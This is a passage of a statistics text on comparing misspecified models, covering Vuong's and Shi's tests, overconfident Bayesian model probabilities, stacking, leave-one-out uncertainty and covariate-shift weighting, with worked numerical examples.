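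Suppose a statistician fits the earlier normal model, with its variance fixed at 1, to normal data with variance 4, and tests whether the mean is 0 when it really is. Here $D = n\bar y^2$ exactly, where $\bar y$ is the sample average. Since $\bar y$ has variance $4/n$, $D$ is exactly 4 times a chi-square, or $4Z^2$ with $Z$ standard normal. The nominal 5% test rejects when $D$ exceeds 3.84, which happens when $|Z|$ exceeds 0.98, so it rejects a true null in 33% of samples. Collecting more data doesn't help because $n$ cancels. If the data instead have variance 1/4, the test rejects a true null only about once in 11,000 samples, but it also misses real effects that a valid test would catch.

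Estimating the variance along with the mean fixes this test, because the entries of $J$ and $K$ for the mean are then equal. But a test of the variance can still fail. For the normal model fitted to the waiting times, the ratio for the variance parameter is 4, so in large samples the test also rejects 33% of the time under the true hypothesis that the variance is 1.

When the null fixes several parameters, $D$ follows a weighted sum of chi-squares with one degree of freedom each. If it fixes all of them, the weights are the eigenvalues of $J^{-1}K$. For a joint test that the waiting times have mean 1 and variance 1, the weights are 4.56 and 0.44. They add up to 5, the penalty found earlier for this model. The nominal 5% test rejects this true null about 27% of the time. A statistician can estimate the weights from the data and simulate the correct threshold, which makes the test valid even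 when the family is wrong.

### Vuong's test

Wilks' theorem can't compare the log-normal with the normal, because neither family contains the other. In 1989, the economist Quang Vuong published a test for such pairs. Its null hypothesis is that the best members of the two families are equally close to the data-generating process in KL divergence:

$$E_g[\log p_1(y|\theta_1^*)] = E_g[\log p_2(y|\theta_2^*)].$$

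Neither family has to be correct. To carry out the test, the statistician fits both models and takes the difference between their log scores on each observation:

$$d_i = \log p_1(y_i|\hat\theta_1) - \log p_2(y_i|\hat\theta_2).$$

With $\bar d$ for the mean of these differences and $s$ for their standard deviation, the statistic is

$$z = \frac{\sqrt n\,\bar d}{s}.$$

This has the form of a paired t-test on log scores. If the null holds and the best members of the two families are different distributions, $z$ is approximately standard normal in large samples. A value above 1.96 favours the first model at the 5% level, and a value below −1.96 favours the second.

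Suppose the differences have a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.6. With 400 observations, $z = 20 \times 0.05/0.6 = 1.67$, which is not significant. With 1,000 observations and the same mean and standard deviation, $z = 2.64$, which is significant. The first model's average lead is the same in both cases, so failing to reject with 400 observations was no evidence that the models were equally close.

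A rejection isn't evidence that the favoured model is good, either. For the waiting times, the differences between the log-normal and the normal have a mean of 0.33 and a standard deviation of about 1.29, so 100 waits typically give a $z$ of about 2.5 in favour of the log-normal, even though both models are false. Checking whether a particular model is correct requires a different kind of test. David Cox introduced one in 1961 that assumes one model is true and uses its rival to look for departures from it. Tests of this kind can reject both models, which Vuong's test can't do because it measures only the difference in fit between them.

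Vuong treated three relationships between families separately:

- *Strictly non-nested* families have no distribution in common. The normal and the log-normal are an example. The $z$ test is meant for this case.
- *Overlapping* families share some distributions, but each also has some of its own. Vuong gave a two-step test for them.
- *Nested* families are those in which one contains the other. The null then says that the larger family gets no closer to the process, and the weighted sum of chi-squares applies.

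Model families overlap more often than they appear to. Liao and Shi (2020), in *A nondegenerate Vuong test and post selection confidence intervals for semi/nonparametric models*, point out that two regressions can overlap even if they share no explanatory variables, because both allow for the possibility that none of their variables matters, in which case they make the same constant prediction. For the complicated models that economists build from theories of behaviour, it is often hard to establish whether two families overlap.

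### When the two closest densities coincide

If the same distribution is the best member of two overlapping families, the difference in log scores at the pseudo-true parameters is zero for every observation. Statisticians call this case *degenerate*. Only errors in estimating the parameters then contribute to $d_i$. The total lead stops growing with $\sqrt n$ and follows a weighted sum of chi-squares, with positive weights for one model's overfitting and negative weights for the other's. The denominator of $z$ shrinks at the same rate as the numerator, so $z$ is a ratio of two random quantities of similar size, and there is no reason to expect it to be normal.

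Two regressions on useless variables show what goes wrong. The outcome is pure noise with variance 1, which both models assume correctly. The first model has $a$ useless variables and the second has $b$ different ones. In large samples,

$$z \approx \frac{\tfrac12(A - B)}{\sqrt{A + B}},$$

where $A$ and $B$ are independent chi-squares with $a$ and $b$ degrees of freedom. With one variable each, this is a normal variable with a standard deviation of 1/2, so the 5% test almost never rejects. With 15 variables against one, the numerator averages 7 and the denominator is around 4, which puts $z$ near 1.75 although neither model is any closer to the truth. Each useless parameter adds half a unit of log-likelihood by fitting noise, and the larger model collects more of these.

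Shi (2014), in *A Nondegenerate Vuong Test*, simulated this comparison of 15 variables with one, using 1,000 observations. The nominal 5% test rejected 32% of the time. In a second version, the variables had small real effects, so the two models no longer coincided but were still equally close to the process, and the test rejected 15% of the time. The test can therefore reject too often even when the models don't coincide exactly, and this can also happen with strictly non-nested families if their best members are similar. For example, the heights of adult men vary by about 4% around their mean, and at that spread a log-normal curve is almost the same as a normal one. Their log scores would typically differ by about 0.05 per man, which is small enough for estimation error to matter even with 1,000 men.

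For overlapping families, Vuong proposed testing for degeneracy before running the $z$ test. The statistician compares $ns^2$ with the distribution it would have if the two families' best members coincided, which is a weighted sum of chi-squares. If $ns^2$ is too small to rule out coincidence, the statistician stops and does not reject the null. Otherwise, the statistician runs the $z$ test.

In Shi's version with small real effects, this two-step test also rejected 15% of the time. The pretest statistic averages about 47 and its 5% threshold is about 26, so the pretest nearly always correctly detects that the best members differ. But the numerator still includes the larger model's head start of 7 units, and its standard deviation is only about 6. Detecting a difference between the two densities is much easier than making that head start negligible. Shi proves that both of Vuong's tests can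 reject a true null at a rate approaching 100% as the larger model gains parameters.

The pretest also makes real differences harder to detect. It uses the variance of $d_i$ to look for a difference between the models, and the variance is less informative than the mean when one model is better. A small $s$ tends to make $z$ large but the pretest less likely to reject.

### Shi's non-degenerate test

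Shi's test corrects the numerator and the denominator of $z$ and then uses a more cautious threshold. Written with the traces from the previous section, the corrected average lead is

$$\bar d - \frac{\mathrm{tr}(J_1^{-1}K_1) - \mathrm{tr}(J_2^{-1}K_2)}{2n}.$$

The correction in Shi's test is only half the penalty in Takeuchi's criterion. Vuong's null hypothesis compares the best member of each family, so the test has to correct for the fitted models' excess fit to old data but not for their loss on new data. A significant result can therefore favour a family whose fitted model predicts worse at the current sample size.

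The denominator can fall close to zero by chance, which makes $z$ enormous. In the worst configuration Shi found, $z$ exceeds 1.96 about 14% of the time, when it should do so 2.5% of the time. Shi therefore adds to $s^2$ a positive constant multiplied by an estimate of how much the estimation errors contribute. No sample can measure precisely enough how close the two best members are, so the threshold has to cover every possible degree of closeness. Shi simulates the statistic for many degrees of closeness, takes the largest threshold, and chooses the constant so that this threshold is about 0.1 above 1.96.

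One of Shi's simulations compared a regression on one variable with a regression on nine or nineteen others, using 250 observations and an estimated error variance. In some runs, the two models were equally close to the process that generated the data. In others, one model was true and its variables explained about 8% of the outcome's variance.

| Test | Variables in larger model | Equally close: picks smaller | Equally close: picks larger | Smaller is true: picks it | Larger is true: picks it |
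|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vuong, one step | 9 | 0% | 8% | 17% | 90% |
| Vuong, two steps | 9 | 0% | 8% | 16% | 79% |
| Shi | 9 | 2% | 1% | 43% | 40% |
| Vuong, one step | 19 | 0% | 28% | 2% | 99% |
| Vuong, two steps | 19 | 0% | 19% | 2% | 43% |
| Shi | 19 | 1% | 1% | 34% | 34% |

In the case with 19 variables, the one-step test selected the larger model 99% of the time when that model was true, but it also selected it in 28% of ties and almost never selected the smaller model when that one was true. Shi's test was about equally good at finding either model. It was rather conservative, rejecting true nulls 2% or 3% of the time instead of the permitted 5%, and it missed the true model in more than half of the runs.

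The one-step test can also reject too often when the models have equal numbers of parameters. In another simulation, each observation was a pair of numbers. One model estimated the mean of the first number and fixed the other mean at zero, and its rival did the reverse. Both assumed variances of 1, but the first number really had a variance of 25. When the models were equally close to the truth, the test rejected up to about 12% of the time, at 100 observations as well as at 500. Subtracting parameter counts would change nothing, because each model has one parameter. The traces are 25 and 1, which gives the first model an advantage of 12 units from overfitting alone.

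Susanne Schennach and Daniel Wilhelm instead split the sample in a way that keeps the ordinary normal threshold valid. In the simulation with pairs, their test also kept false rejections near or below 5%, but it rejected half of the time only when the true mean was about twice as large as Shi's test required.

Shi then returned to Stephen Coate and Michael Conlin's comparison of theories about why people vote, which used data from 363 local referendums on liquor laws in Texas between 1976 and 1996. In their *group rule-utilitarian* model, supporters and opponents each follow the turnout rule that would be best for their side. In the *intensity* model, people vote if the burden of voting is low enough compared with how strongly their side feels. A third model was a plain regression with no theory of behaviour.

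| Comparison | Log-likelihoods | p-value, Vuong | p-value, Shi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group rule-utilitarian against intensity | 748.59, 706.41 | 0.037 | 0.142 |
| Group rule-utilitarian against regression | 748.59, 662.90 | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| Intensity against regression | 706.41, 662.90 | 0.105 | 0.073 |

A p-value is the probability of a lead at least as large as the one observed if the null holds, so a value below 0.05 means rejection at the 5% level. Coate and Conlin concluded that the group rule-utilitarian model was significantly closer to the truth than both rivals. Only its advantage over the regression remains significant under Shi's test. Its lead over the intensity model is 42 units of log-likelihood, enough to offset AIC's penalty for 42 extra parameters, but could plausibly be due to chance. The correction lowered the p-value for the intensity model against the regression, so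 it doesn't always weaken the evidence.

For nested families, Shi's method gives a one-sided test of whether the larger family is closer to the true distribution. The test stays valid even if the larger family is also wrong, and it can replace the chi-square test that failed for the normal mean.

### Models with unknown curves

Many regressions in economics don't specify a formula for every relationship. For example, a model may assume only that wages vary smoothly with age. Statisticians approximate the unknown curve with a sum of simpler ones, using more terms as the sample grows. The number of parameters then has no fixed limit, which increases the larger model's head start and makes Shi's threshold hard to compute.

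Liao and Shi found that a large number of parameters also makes part of the problem easier. The estimation errors contribute a weighted sum of chi-squares, and a sum of many independent terms is close to normal as long as no few terms dominate it. Once the statistician has removed its average from the numerator, the corrected lead is approximately normal whether the best members coincide or not. Let $\lambda_j$ be the weights in that sum, with opposite signs for the two models. Liao and Shi replace $ns^2$ in the denominator with

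$$ns^2 - \tfrac12\sum_j \lambda_j^2,$$

because $ns^2$ counts the variance from estimation twice. They also set a minimum of $\tfrac12\sum_j\lambda_j^2$ so that the result can't be zero or negative. The statistic can then use the ordinary threshold of 1.96, with no pretest and no simulation. The theory requires the number of parameters to grow with the sample, but the authors report that the test works well with as few as seven parameters in total.

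Liao and Shi's main simulation compared two models that were equally close to the process. One was a straight line in one variable, and the other combined a second variable with an unknown curve in a third. With samples of 500 and 1,000, the uncorrected test was strongly biased towards the flexible model in one-sided comparisons. The corrected test rejected close to 5% of the time in both directions, and somewhat less often when the two models' best members were nearly the same. Liao and Shi warn that researchers could exploit the uncorrected test's bias by adding needless complexity to a model they favour.

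Liao and Shi's version also works with other measures of fit, such as squared error. If the test doesn't reject, they suggest keeping a benchmark model chosen beforehand because it is simple or easy to interpret. When researchers use the same data to select a model and then estimate its parameters, the usual confidence intervals can cover the pseudo-true value much less often than their nominal rate, especially for a model that the test seldom selects. Liao and Shi derive wider intervals that account for the selection.

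### Zero-inflated counts

One popular use of Vuong's $z$ test fails for a different reason. Counts such as visits to a doctor often include more zeros than the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts, would predict. A *zero-inflated* model adds a probability $\gamma$ that the count is zero regardless of anything else:

$$P(0) = \gamma + (1-\gamma)f(0), \qquad P(y) = (1-\gamma)f(y) \text{ for } y \ge 1,$$

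where $f$ is the Poisson distribution. Researchers often use the $z$ test to decide whether they need $\gamma$. Wilson (2015), in *The misuse of the Vuong test for non-nested models*, traces the habit partly to statistical software. The help page of a widely used package offered this very comparison as an example of models that don't nest.

But the zero-inflated model becomes the ordinary one at $\gamma = 0$, which is on the boundary of the allowed values because $\gamma$ is a probability. The theorems of Wilks and Vuong both require the estimate to be able to fall on either side of the pseudo-true value. When the counts are Poisson, an unrestricted estimate of $\gamma$ would often be negative, and the restriction stops it at zero. Wilson fitted both models to 100,000 samples of 100 Poisson counts. If the test statistic were standard normal, it would be negative in about half of the samples,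 but its smallest value was −0.00082.

Software usually writes $\gamma$ as a function such as $e^t/(1+e^t)$, which is never exactly zero. Some researchers concluded from this that the models are not nested. Wilson replies that $\gamma$ still approaches zero as $t \to -\infty$, which violates another of Vuong's conditions, that the parameter space be closed and bounded. Subtracting an AIC or BIC penalty doesn't help either, because it shifts the statistic's distribution by a constant without changing its shape.

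For contrast, Wilson simulated two Poisson regressions with different pairs of variables, and $z$ looked normal. Wilson calls these regressions strictly non-nested, but by the definition above they overlap, since both include the case where no variable matters. $z$ probably looked normal because the variables had real effects, which made the two models' best members different. This result shows that the $z$ test can work for Poisson models, but not that it works for every pair that isn't nested.

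Wilson also objects to researchers taking a rejection of Vuong's null as evidence of a separate source of extra zeros. Rejection means only that one model is closer to the process than the other. One way to get a valid test is to let $\gamma$ be negative, so that the model can describe too few zeros as well as too many. The value $\gamma = 0$ is then in the interior of the parameter's range, so a test for nested models applies.

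### Counting wins instead of averaging scores

Vuong's test averages the differences $d_i$, so a few extreme observations can decide the result. The political scientist Kevin Clarke proposed a distribution-free alternative that uses only the signs of the differences. It counts the observations on which the first model has the higher log score and compares the count with what a fair coin would give.

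Clarke's sign test differs from Vuong's test in its null hypothesis as well as its method. Clarke's null is that the *median* log-likelihood difference is zero, while equal KL divergence means that the *mean* difference is zero. Suppose one model's log-likelihood is higher than the other's by 0.1 on 90% of observations and lower by 2 on the other 10%. Its mean difference is −0.11, so it is further from the data-generating process in KL divergence. With 400 observations, Vuong's $z$ is about −3.5 against this model, while about 360 observations favour it in Clarke's test. Both results are correct for their own null hypotheses, but Clarke's test ignores the size of the differences.

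### More data from the same distribution

Like the information criteria, all these tests compare averages over $g$. If one family is closer to $g$, the expected $z$ grows with $\sqrt n$. At the first counter, the typical $z$ in favour of the log-normal rises from 2.5 with 100 waits to 8 with 1,000 and 25 with 10,000.

The sign of $z$ reverses at the second counter, where the normal model gives every customer's wait a higher likelihood. If the waits there are spread evenly between one and three minutes, applying the same formula to the two models already fitted gives a $z$ of about −11 after only ten customers. More waits from the first counter could not have revealed this through $z$, which would have kept rising.

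## Bayesian model probabilities when no model is true

A likelihood-ratio test can end without favouring either model. A Bayesian comparison always gives each model a probability, and the probabilities add up to 1. It starts from the marginal likelihood of each candidate $M_k$, the quantity that BIC approximates. Write $m_k$ or $p(y|M_k)$ for it, and let $q_k$ be the probability that the statistician gives the model before seeing the data, often the same for all. By Bayes' theorem, the *posterior probability* of a model is its share of the total:

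$$\Pr(M_k|y) = \frac{q_k m_k}{\sum_j q_j m_j}.$$

The *Bayes factor*, $B_{12}$, is the ratio of two models' marginal likelihoods. If two models start out equally probable, a Bayes factor of 99 gives the first a posterior probability of 99%.

### What the probability can mean

If every model on the list is false, these numbers can't be the probabilities that the models are true, because those are all zero.

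One interpretation treats the model probabilities as the betting odds that would be fair if one of the listed models were guaranteed to be true. Yao's utility scheme, which assigns a utility of 1 to naming the model that generated the data, makes this precise, but only for the M-closed setting. In *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, Yang and Zhu (2018) describe a position that defends these odds even when none of the models is true. On this view, Bayes' theorem correctly summarises the evidence in the prior and the likelihood, and any strange result is a "user error" because the user left the true model off the list.

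If $M_1$ generated the data, with parameters drawn from its prior, then $p(y|M_2)/p(y|M_1)$ averages at most 1. A ratio of 99 or more in favour of $M_2$ therefore has probability at most 1/99. This bound does not apply if neither model generated the data.

A second answer treats the marginal likelihood as a record of predictions. By the chain rule of probability,

$$\log p(y|M_k) = \sum_{i=1}^n \log p(y_i|y_1,\dots,y_{i-1},M_k),$$

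which is the total log score of a forecaster who predicts each observation from the earlier ones. This makes sense for false models too. Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, count the connection to forecasting among the attractions of Bayesian comparison.

But the total includes the earliest forecasts, which come almost entirely from the prior. Yao gives an example with observations close to zero and a normal model whose unknown mean has a prior standard deviation of 10. Increasing that standard deviation to 100 or 1,000 divides the marginal likelihood by about 10 or 100, although the fitted model hardly changes. Nearly all of that drop comes from the forecast of the first observation. The early forecasts also explain why BIC still favoured the false Family A after Family B had begun to predict better. B's later gains had not yet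 offset its poor forecasts from small samples.

The most sceptical view is that the probabilities mean nothing outside the M-closed setting. Yao comes close to this view, calling the results in M-open problems "practically spurious and overconfident". I think this criticism is right about the probabilities but too harsh on the marginal likelihoods, which still compare the forecasts of false models. The problem arises when the statistician exponentiates a difference in total log score to get odds.

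### Why the posterior goes to 0 or 1

In large samples, the log Bayes factor is approximately

$$\log B_{12} \approx n(KL_2 - KL_1) + \omega\sqrt n\,Z - \frac{P_1-P_2}{2}\log n,$$

where $KL_k$ is the divergence of each family's best member, $\omega$ is the standard deviation of the difference between their log scores on one observation, $Z$ is roughly standard normal, and $P_k$ counts parameters. If one family is closer to the process, the first term eventually dominates and the posterior probability of that family goes to 1. For the waiting times, the log-normal's advantage of 0.33 per observation typically gives it odds of more than 100 trillion to one after 100 waits, even though it is false.

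If the two families are equally close to the true distribution, the first term is zero. The log Bayes factor then fluctuates over a range that grows with $\sqrt n$, and exponentiating it gives extreme odds for one family or the other. Vuong's test divides the same lead by its standard deviation, so a lead of this size counts as ordinary chance variation.

Yang and Zhu illustrate this with a fair coin. In one model the probability of heads is 0.4, and in the other it is 0.6. Each model has a prior probability of ½. Suppose 1,000 tosses give 506 heads, an ordinary result for a fair coin. The odds in favour of the 0.6 model are $1.5^{12}$, or about 130 to 1, so its posterior probability is 99.2%. Vuong's $z$ for the same data is 0.38.

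| Tosses of a fair coin | Data sets in which neither model exceeds 99% |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 27.2% |
| 10,000 | 8.8% |
| 100,000 | 2.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9% |

More data make the problem worse. The result also depends on the best members of the two families being different distributions. In another of Yang and Zhu's examples, a balance has a negative bias under one model and a positive bias under the other. Its true bias is zero, so both families come closest to the truth at zero. If the models have the correct error variance, the posterior probability of each is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across data sets, however large the sample. If their variance is nine times too small, one model gets a probability above 99% in about 44% of large data sets, compared with 2% when the variance is correct.

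Exact ties are rare, but near-ties behave similarly until the sample is very large. When Yang and Zhu replaced 0.4 with 0.42, which is closer to the truth, the worse model (0.6) received more than 99% of the posterior probability in 14.8% of data sets of 1,000 tosses. This happened in more than 1% of data sets at every sample size from 36 to 11,611. It did not happen when both models erred in the same direction, as with 0.4 and 0.42.

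Yang and Zhu were mainly concerned with evolutionary trees, which biologists infer from DNA using a model of how sequences change. That model is wrong whichever tree is right. The first Bayesian analysis of such trees gave a tree of five great apes a probability of 0.9999 from only 739 DNA sites. Probabilities of 100% are now so common that biologists often report only the lower ones. In one simulation, the analysis wrongly assumed that all sites evolve at the same rate, and the true tree was only slightly better than its rivals. With 10,000 sites, a wrong tree received a probability above 99% in 16.6% of data sets.

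### Two published comparisons and a formula

Oelrich and colleagues looked for the same instability in published work. Frank Smets and Rafael Wouters had compared a base model of seven economic time series with eight restricted versions of it. One restricted version received a posterior probability of 0.99 and the base model received 0.01, but Smets and Wouters kept using the base model. Oelrich and colleagues created 1,000 artificial data sets by resampling blocks of the original series (a *bootstrap*) and repeated the comparison on each. In 35% of the data sets, one model's probability exceeded 0.99, but it was not always the same model. Five different models exceeded 0.99 in at least one data set.

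The other study asked which of three brain regions receives the signal when people hear speech. The posterior probability of one region was 1.00 to two decimal places. When Oelrich and colleagues resampled the 25 participants, some resampled groups gave conclusive evidence for a different region.

They then derived the variance of the log Bayes factor for two linear regressions that assume the same error variance $\sigma^2$, when the true error variance is $\sigma_*^2$:

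$$Var(\log B_{12}) = \frac{\sigma_*^2}{\sigma^2}\frac{\|\hat\mu_1-\hat\mu_2\|^2}{\sigma^2} + \frac12\left(\frac{\sigma_*^2}{\sigma^2}\right)^2\|H_1-H_2\|_F^2.$$

The first term depends on how far apart the two models' best predictions, $\hat\mu_1$ and $\hat\mu_2$, are. In the second, $\|H_1-H_2\|_F^2$ measures the flexibility that the models don't share. Underestimating the error variance inflates both terms. Suppose the best predictions differ by half a standard deviation on each of 400 observations. If the assumed variance is right, the first term is 100, so the log Bayes factor has a standard deviation of about 10. A change of that size multiplies or divides the odds by about 22,000. If the true variance is four times the assumed one, the standard deviation is about 20.

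The formula does not depend directly on how wrong the models are, but very wrong models can differ more from each other. A few widely separated models are therefore more likely to produce overconfidence than a dense set of similar ones.

Huggins and Miller (2020), in *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors*, propose averaging the posterior probabilities over many bootstrapped data sets. For the coin with 506 heads, this would lower the probability of the 0.6 model from 99.2% to about 65%. They report more stable results in variable selection and in inferring evolutionary trees. The averaged probability is easier to reproduce, but it still divides belief among models that are all false.

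### Stacking

*Stacking* drops the probabilities and looks for the weights that make the models predict best together. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, choose the weights by maximising the leave-one-out log score of the combined forecast:

$$\max_w \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \log\sum_k w_k\,p(y_i|y_{-i},M_k), \qquad w_k\ge0,\quad \sum_k w_k=1,$$

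where $y_{-i}$ is all the data except $y_i$. Weighting by posterior probability instead is called *Bayesian model averaging*. With 506 heads, model averaging predicts heads with a probability of 0.598. Stacking gives weights of 0.47 and 0.53 to the two coin models, and so predicts 0.506.

Model averaging and stacking still differ in large samples. If a coin is fair and the two models put the probability of heads at 0.42 and 0.6, model averaging eventually puts all its weight on 0.42, because it is closer to 0.5. Stacking converges on weights of about 0.56 and 0.44, which reproduce the fair coin exactly. The worse model gets 44% of the weight because its errors offset those of the better one. A stacking weight therefore measures a model's contribution to the combination, and Yao warns that the model with the largest weight is not necessarily the best one to use alone.

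Adding a copy of a model to the list also leaves stacking's best combined forecast unchanged, whereas model averaging with equal prior probabilities gives that model a second share of the prior probability. A very wide prior distorts stacking much less than it distorts the marginal likelihood, because each forecast in stacking uses all but one of the observations.

If the true model is on the list, stacking and model averaging need not conflict. Yao shows that when the posterior probabilities describe one's beliefs about future data, they are also the weights with the best expected log score. *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings* (2016) justifies stacking as the best Bayesian decision in large samples for M-complete problems, but its proof does not carry over to M-open ones, where the convergence it relies on is undefined. The case for stacking in M-open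 settings rests mostly on its performance in simulations and on real data, which led Yao and colleagues to recommend it over model averaging. A later version, *hierarchical stacking*, lets the weights vary with the input, since a model that is worse overall may be better for some inputs.

### How uncertain is a leave-one-out comparison?

Leave-one-out scores vary from sample to sample too. The usual standard error for the difference between two models' scores is $\sqrt n$ times the standard deviation of the differences on individual observations, as in Vuong's test. Sivula, Magnusson and colleagues tested this standard error on simulated regressions with 16 to 1,024 observations in *Uncertainty in Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation Based Model Comparison* (2020), and found three situations in which it can be misleading.

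**Similar predictions.** Suppose the larger of two regressions has one extra variable that has no real effect, and let $Z$ be its estimated coefficient divided by the standard error. In large samples, and with the correct error variance,

$$\text{estimated lead of the larger model} \approx \frac{Z^2}{2}-1, \qquad \text{actual lead} \approx -\frac{Z^2}{2}.$$

The larger model therefore looks best in the samples where it predicts worst. The error in the estimate is $Z^2-1$, which is strongly skewed at every sample size. Its standard deviation is 1.41, while the reported standard error is about $|Z|$, which averages 0.8. Sivula and colleagues found the same negative correlation in their simulations and proved that the skewness does not fade with more data. The choice between the models matters little here, because they predict almost equally well. Sivula and colleagues suggest looking at the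 posterior distribution of the extra coefficient instead.

Sivula and colleagues shifted one observation by 20 standard deviations, creating an outlier that neither model allowed for. This biased the estimated difference between the models, which could be too large, too small or have the wrong sign, depending on the case. A better standard error would only put a narrower interval around the wrong value.

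With fewer than about 100 observations, the standard error is unreliable even when the models are well specified and predict differently. More data is needed if the predictions differ only slightly or the models are slightly misspecified.

Replacing the normal approximation with a *Bayesian bootstrap*, which reweights the observations at random, brought no practical benefit. For a few models, Sivula and colleagues recommend comparing each with the highest-scoring one, and averaging the models if none is clearly best. They advise against using cross-validation directly to choose among many models, because the winner's score is then likely to depend too much on chance.

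### Should model checking come first?

Their advice on outliers is to check the models, and improve them if necessary, before comparing them. One could extend this advice to every comparison in which all the candidates are false, and find out what is wrong with them before ranking them. A common check is to simulate data from the fitted model and see whether the real data look similar.

The coin with 506 heads supports this view. The 0.6 model predicts about 600 heads with a standard deviation of 15.5, so the observed count is six standard deviations away, and the 0.4 model fits even worse. Anyone who ran the check would reject both models and estimate the probability of heads instead, which removes the paradox.

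With less data, the check can miss the problem, because the posterior can become overconfident before there are enough data to show that the favoured model is wrong. For example, a fair coin is tossed 200 times, and two models put the probability of heads at 0.42 and 0.6. In about 11% of such data sets, 109 heads being one case, the 0.6 model gets a posterior probability above 99% and also passes a check at the 5% level.

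But with enough data, a sufficiently sensitive check will reject any false model, so if only models that pass could be compared, there would eventually be none left to compare. Checking first is worthwhile because it finds fixable errors, but it doesn't rank the remaining models. Yang and Zhu note that biologists already use such checks widely and have spent three decades developing richer models of evolution, yet the extreme probabilities persist. Biologists also can't always avoid these probabilities by adding the missing model to the list. In the tree simulations, the missing model is a tree in which several species split off at the same moment, which may be biologically implausible.

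## How the best model changes with the input distribution

Most predictive models describe an *output* given an *input*, such as the price of a house given its size. In deployment, a model may meet the same inputs as in training but in different proportions. Statisticians call this *covariate shift*, because "covariate" is an older word for an input. Kimura and Hino (2023), in *Information Geometrically Generalized Covariate Shift Adaptation*, define it by three conditions:

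- Inputs have one distribution in training and another in deployment.
- The output depends on the input in the same way in both.
- Every input that can occur in deployment can also occur in training.

Suppose a model of house prices is trained mostly on small flats and used mostly on large houses. This is covariate shift if homes of a given size have the same distribution of prices in both settings. If prices have risen since the training data were collected, that condition fails and the corrections below no longer work.

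### A correct model is closest under every mix

Let $f(x)$ be the distribution of inputs, and let $D(x)$ be a model's KL divergence on cases with input $x$. The model's overall divergence is

$$\int f(x)\,D(x)\,dx.$$

Tian (2024) uses this kind of average in *Lecture 3* to explain why the true parameter remains the best one after a shift. A correct model has $D(x) = 0$ at every input, so no other model can have a smaller average, whatever $f$ is.

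A wrong model has a positive $D(x)$ at some inputs, and changing its parameters usually lowers the divergence at some inputs while raising it at others. Suppose 90% of training cases are of a common type and 10% are of a rare type. Within each type the outputs are normal with variance 1, and their mean is 0 for the common type and 0.2 for the rare type. A model that predicts a single mean $\mu$ for both types has a divergence of $\mu^2/2$ on common cases and $(\mu-0.2)^2/2$ on rare ones. Its pseudo-true parameter is 0.02 under the training mix, but 0.1 if the two types are equally frequent in deployment. A model with a separate mean for each type is correct, and its best values are 0 and 0.2 under any mix.

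### A rank reversal with two groups

A change in the input distribution can also reverse the ranking of two models that are already fitted. Suppose Model 1 has a divergence of 0.2 on common cases and 1.0 on rare ones, while Model 2 has 0.3 on common cases and 0.4 on rare ones.

| Share of rare cases | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (training) | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| One in seven | 0.31 | 0.31 |
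| 50% | 0.60 | 0.35 |

Model 1 is closer to the process on the training distribution, but Model 2 is closer when common and rare cases are equally frequent. Model 1 does better by 0.1 on each common case and worse by 0.6 on each rare one, so Model 2 becomes the closer model once rare cases exceed one in seven, which is not far above their training share of one in ten.

The overall training scores, 0.28 and 0.31, don't show this, but separate scores for each group would. If Model 1 had the lower divergence in both groups, no change in the groups' proportions could reverse the ranking.

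### Weighting the training cases

The training data can still show which model is better at an even split, because they contain both types of case. They just contain them in the wrong proportions. The correction uses the *density ratio*,

$$w(x) = \frac{f_{dep}(x)}{f_{tr}(x)},$$

where $f_{tr}$ and $f_{dep}$ are the input distributions in training and deployment. In the example, common cases get a weight of $0.5/0.9 = 0.56$ and rare cases get $0.5/0.1 = 5$. For any score $s$ with an average of $\bar s(x)$ at input $x$,

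$$E_{tr}[w(x)\,s] = \int \frac{f_{dep}(x)}{f_{tr}(x)}\,\bar s(x)\,f_{tr}(x)\,dx = \int \bar s(x)\,f_{dep}(x)\,dx = E_{dep}[s].$$

A weighted average over training cases therefore estimates the plain average over deployment cases.

Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, applied this identity to model fitting. The method chooses the parameters that maximise

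$$\sum_{i=1}^n w(x_i)^\lambda \log p(y_i|x_i,\theta), \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1.$$

Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives ordinary maximum likelihood. With $\lambda = 1$, the estimate converges to the pseudo-true parameter for the deployment distribution, which would be 0.1 for the single-mean model. Survey statisticians already used such weights to correct for samples that over-represent some groups.

Full weighting has a cost, because a few cases can dominate the estimate. The usual measure of this cost is the *effective sample size*:

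$$n_{eff} = \frac{(\sum_i w_i)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

With 900 common and 100 rare cases, the weights sum to 1,000 and their squares sum to 2,778, so the effective sample size is 360. If outputs are equally variable in both groups, the weighted average of the 1,000 cases is only as precise as a plain average of 360 cases split evenly between the groups. The 100 rare cases account for 90% of the sum of squared weights. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) gives the same warning about least-squares regression and uses the exponent $\lambda$ to control the strength of the correction.

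An intermediate exponent works best for the single-mean model with 280 training cases. The errors below are measured from 0.1, the best value for an even split.

| Exponent $\lambda$ | Rare cases' share of the total weight | Effective size of 1,000 cases | Mean squared error with 280 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1,000 | 0.0100 |
| ½ | 25% | 800 | 0.0070 |
| 1 | 50% | 360 | 0.0100 |

Without weights, most of the error is bias, because the fit converges to 0.02 instead of 0.1. Full weights remove almost all the bias but nearly triple the variance. At this sample size the two fits happen to have the same error, and using the square root of the weights reduces it by about 30%. With more data, variance matters less and the best exponent on the weights moves towards 1.

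There are other ways to flatten the weights. Kimura and Hino describe one that replaces the density ratio with

$$\frac{f_{dep}(x)}{\lambda f_{tr}(x) + (1-\lambda) f_{dep}(x)},$$

which can never exceed $1/(1-\lambda)$. They show that this formula and Shimodaira's both belong to a larger family with two adjustable numbers.

### Shimodaira's information criterion

The best exponent depends on how wrong the model is, which is unknown, so Shimodaira proposed choosing the exponent with an information criterion. The criterion scores the fitted model on the training cases using the full weights, whatever exponent the fit used, because the target is always the deployment distribution. Like AIC, it then corrects for using the same data to both fit and score the model.

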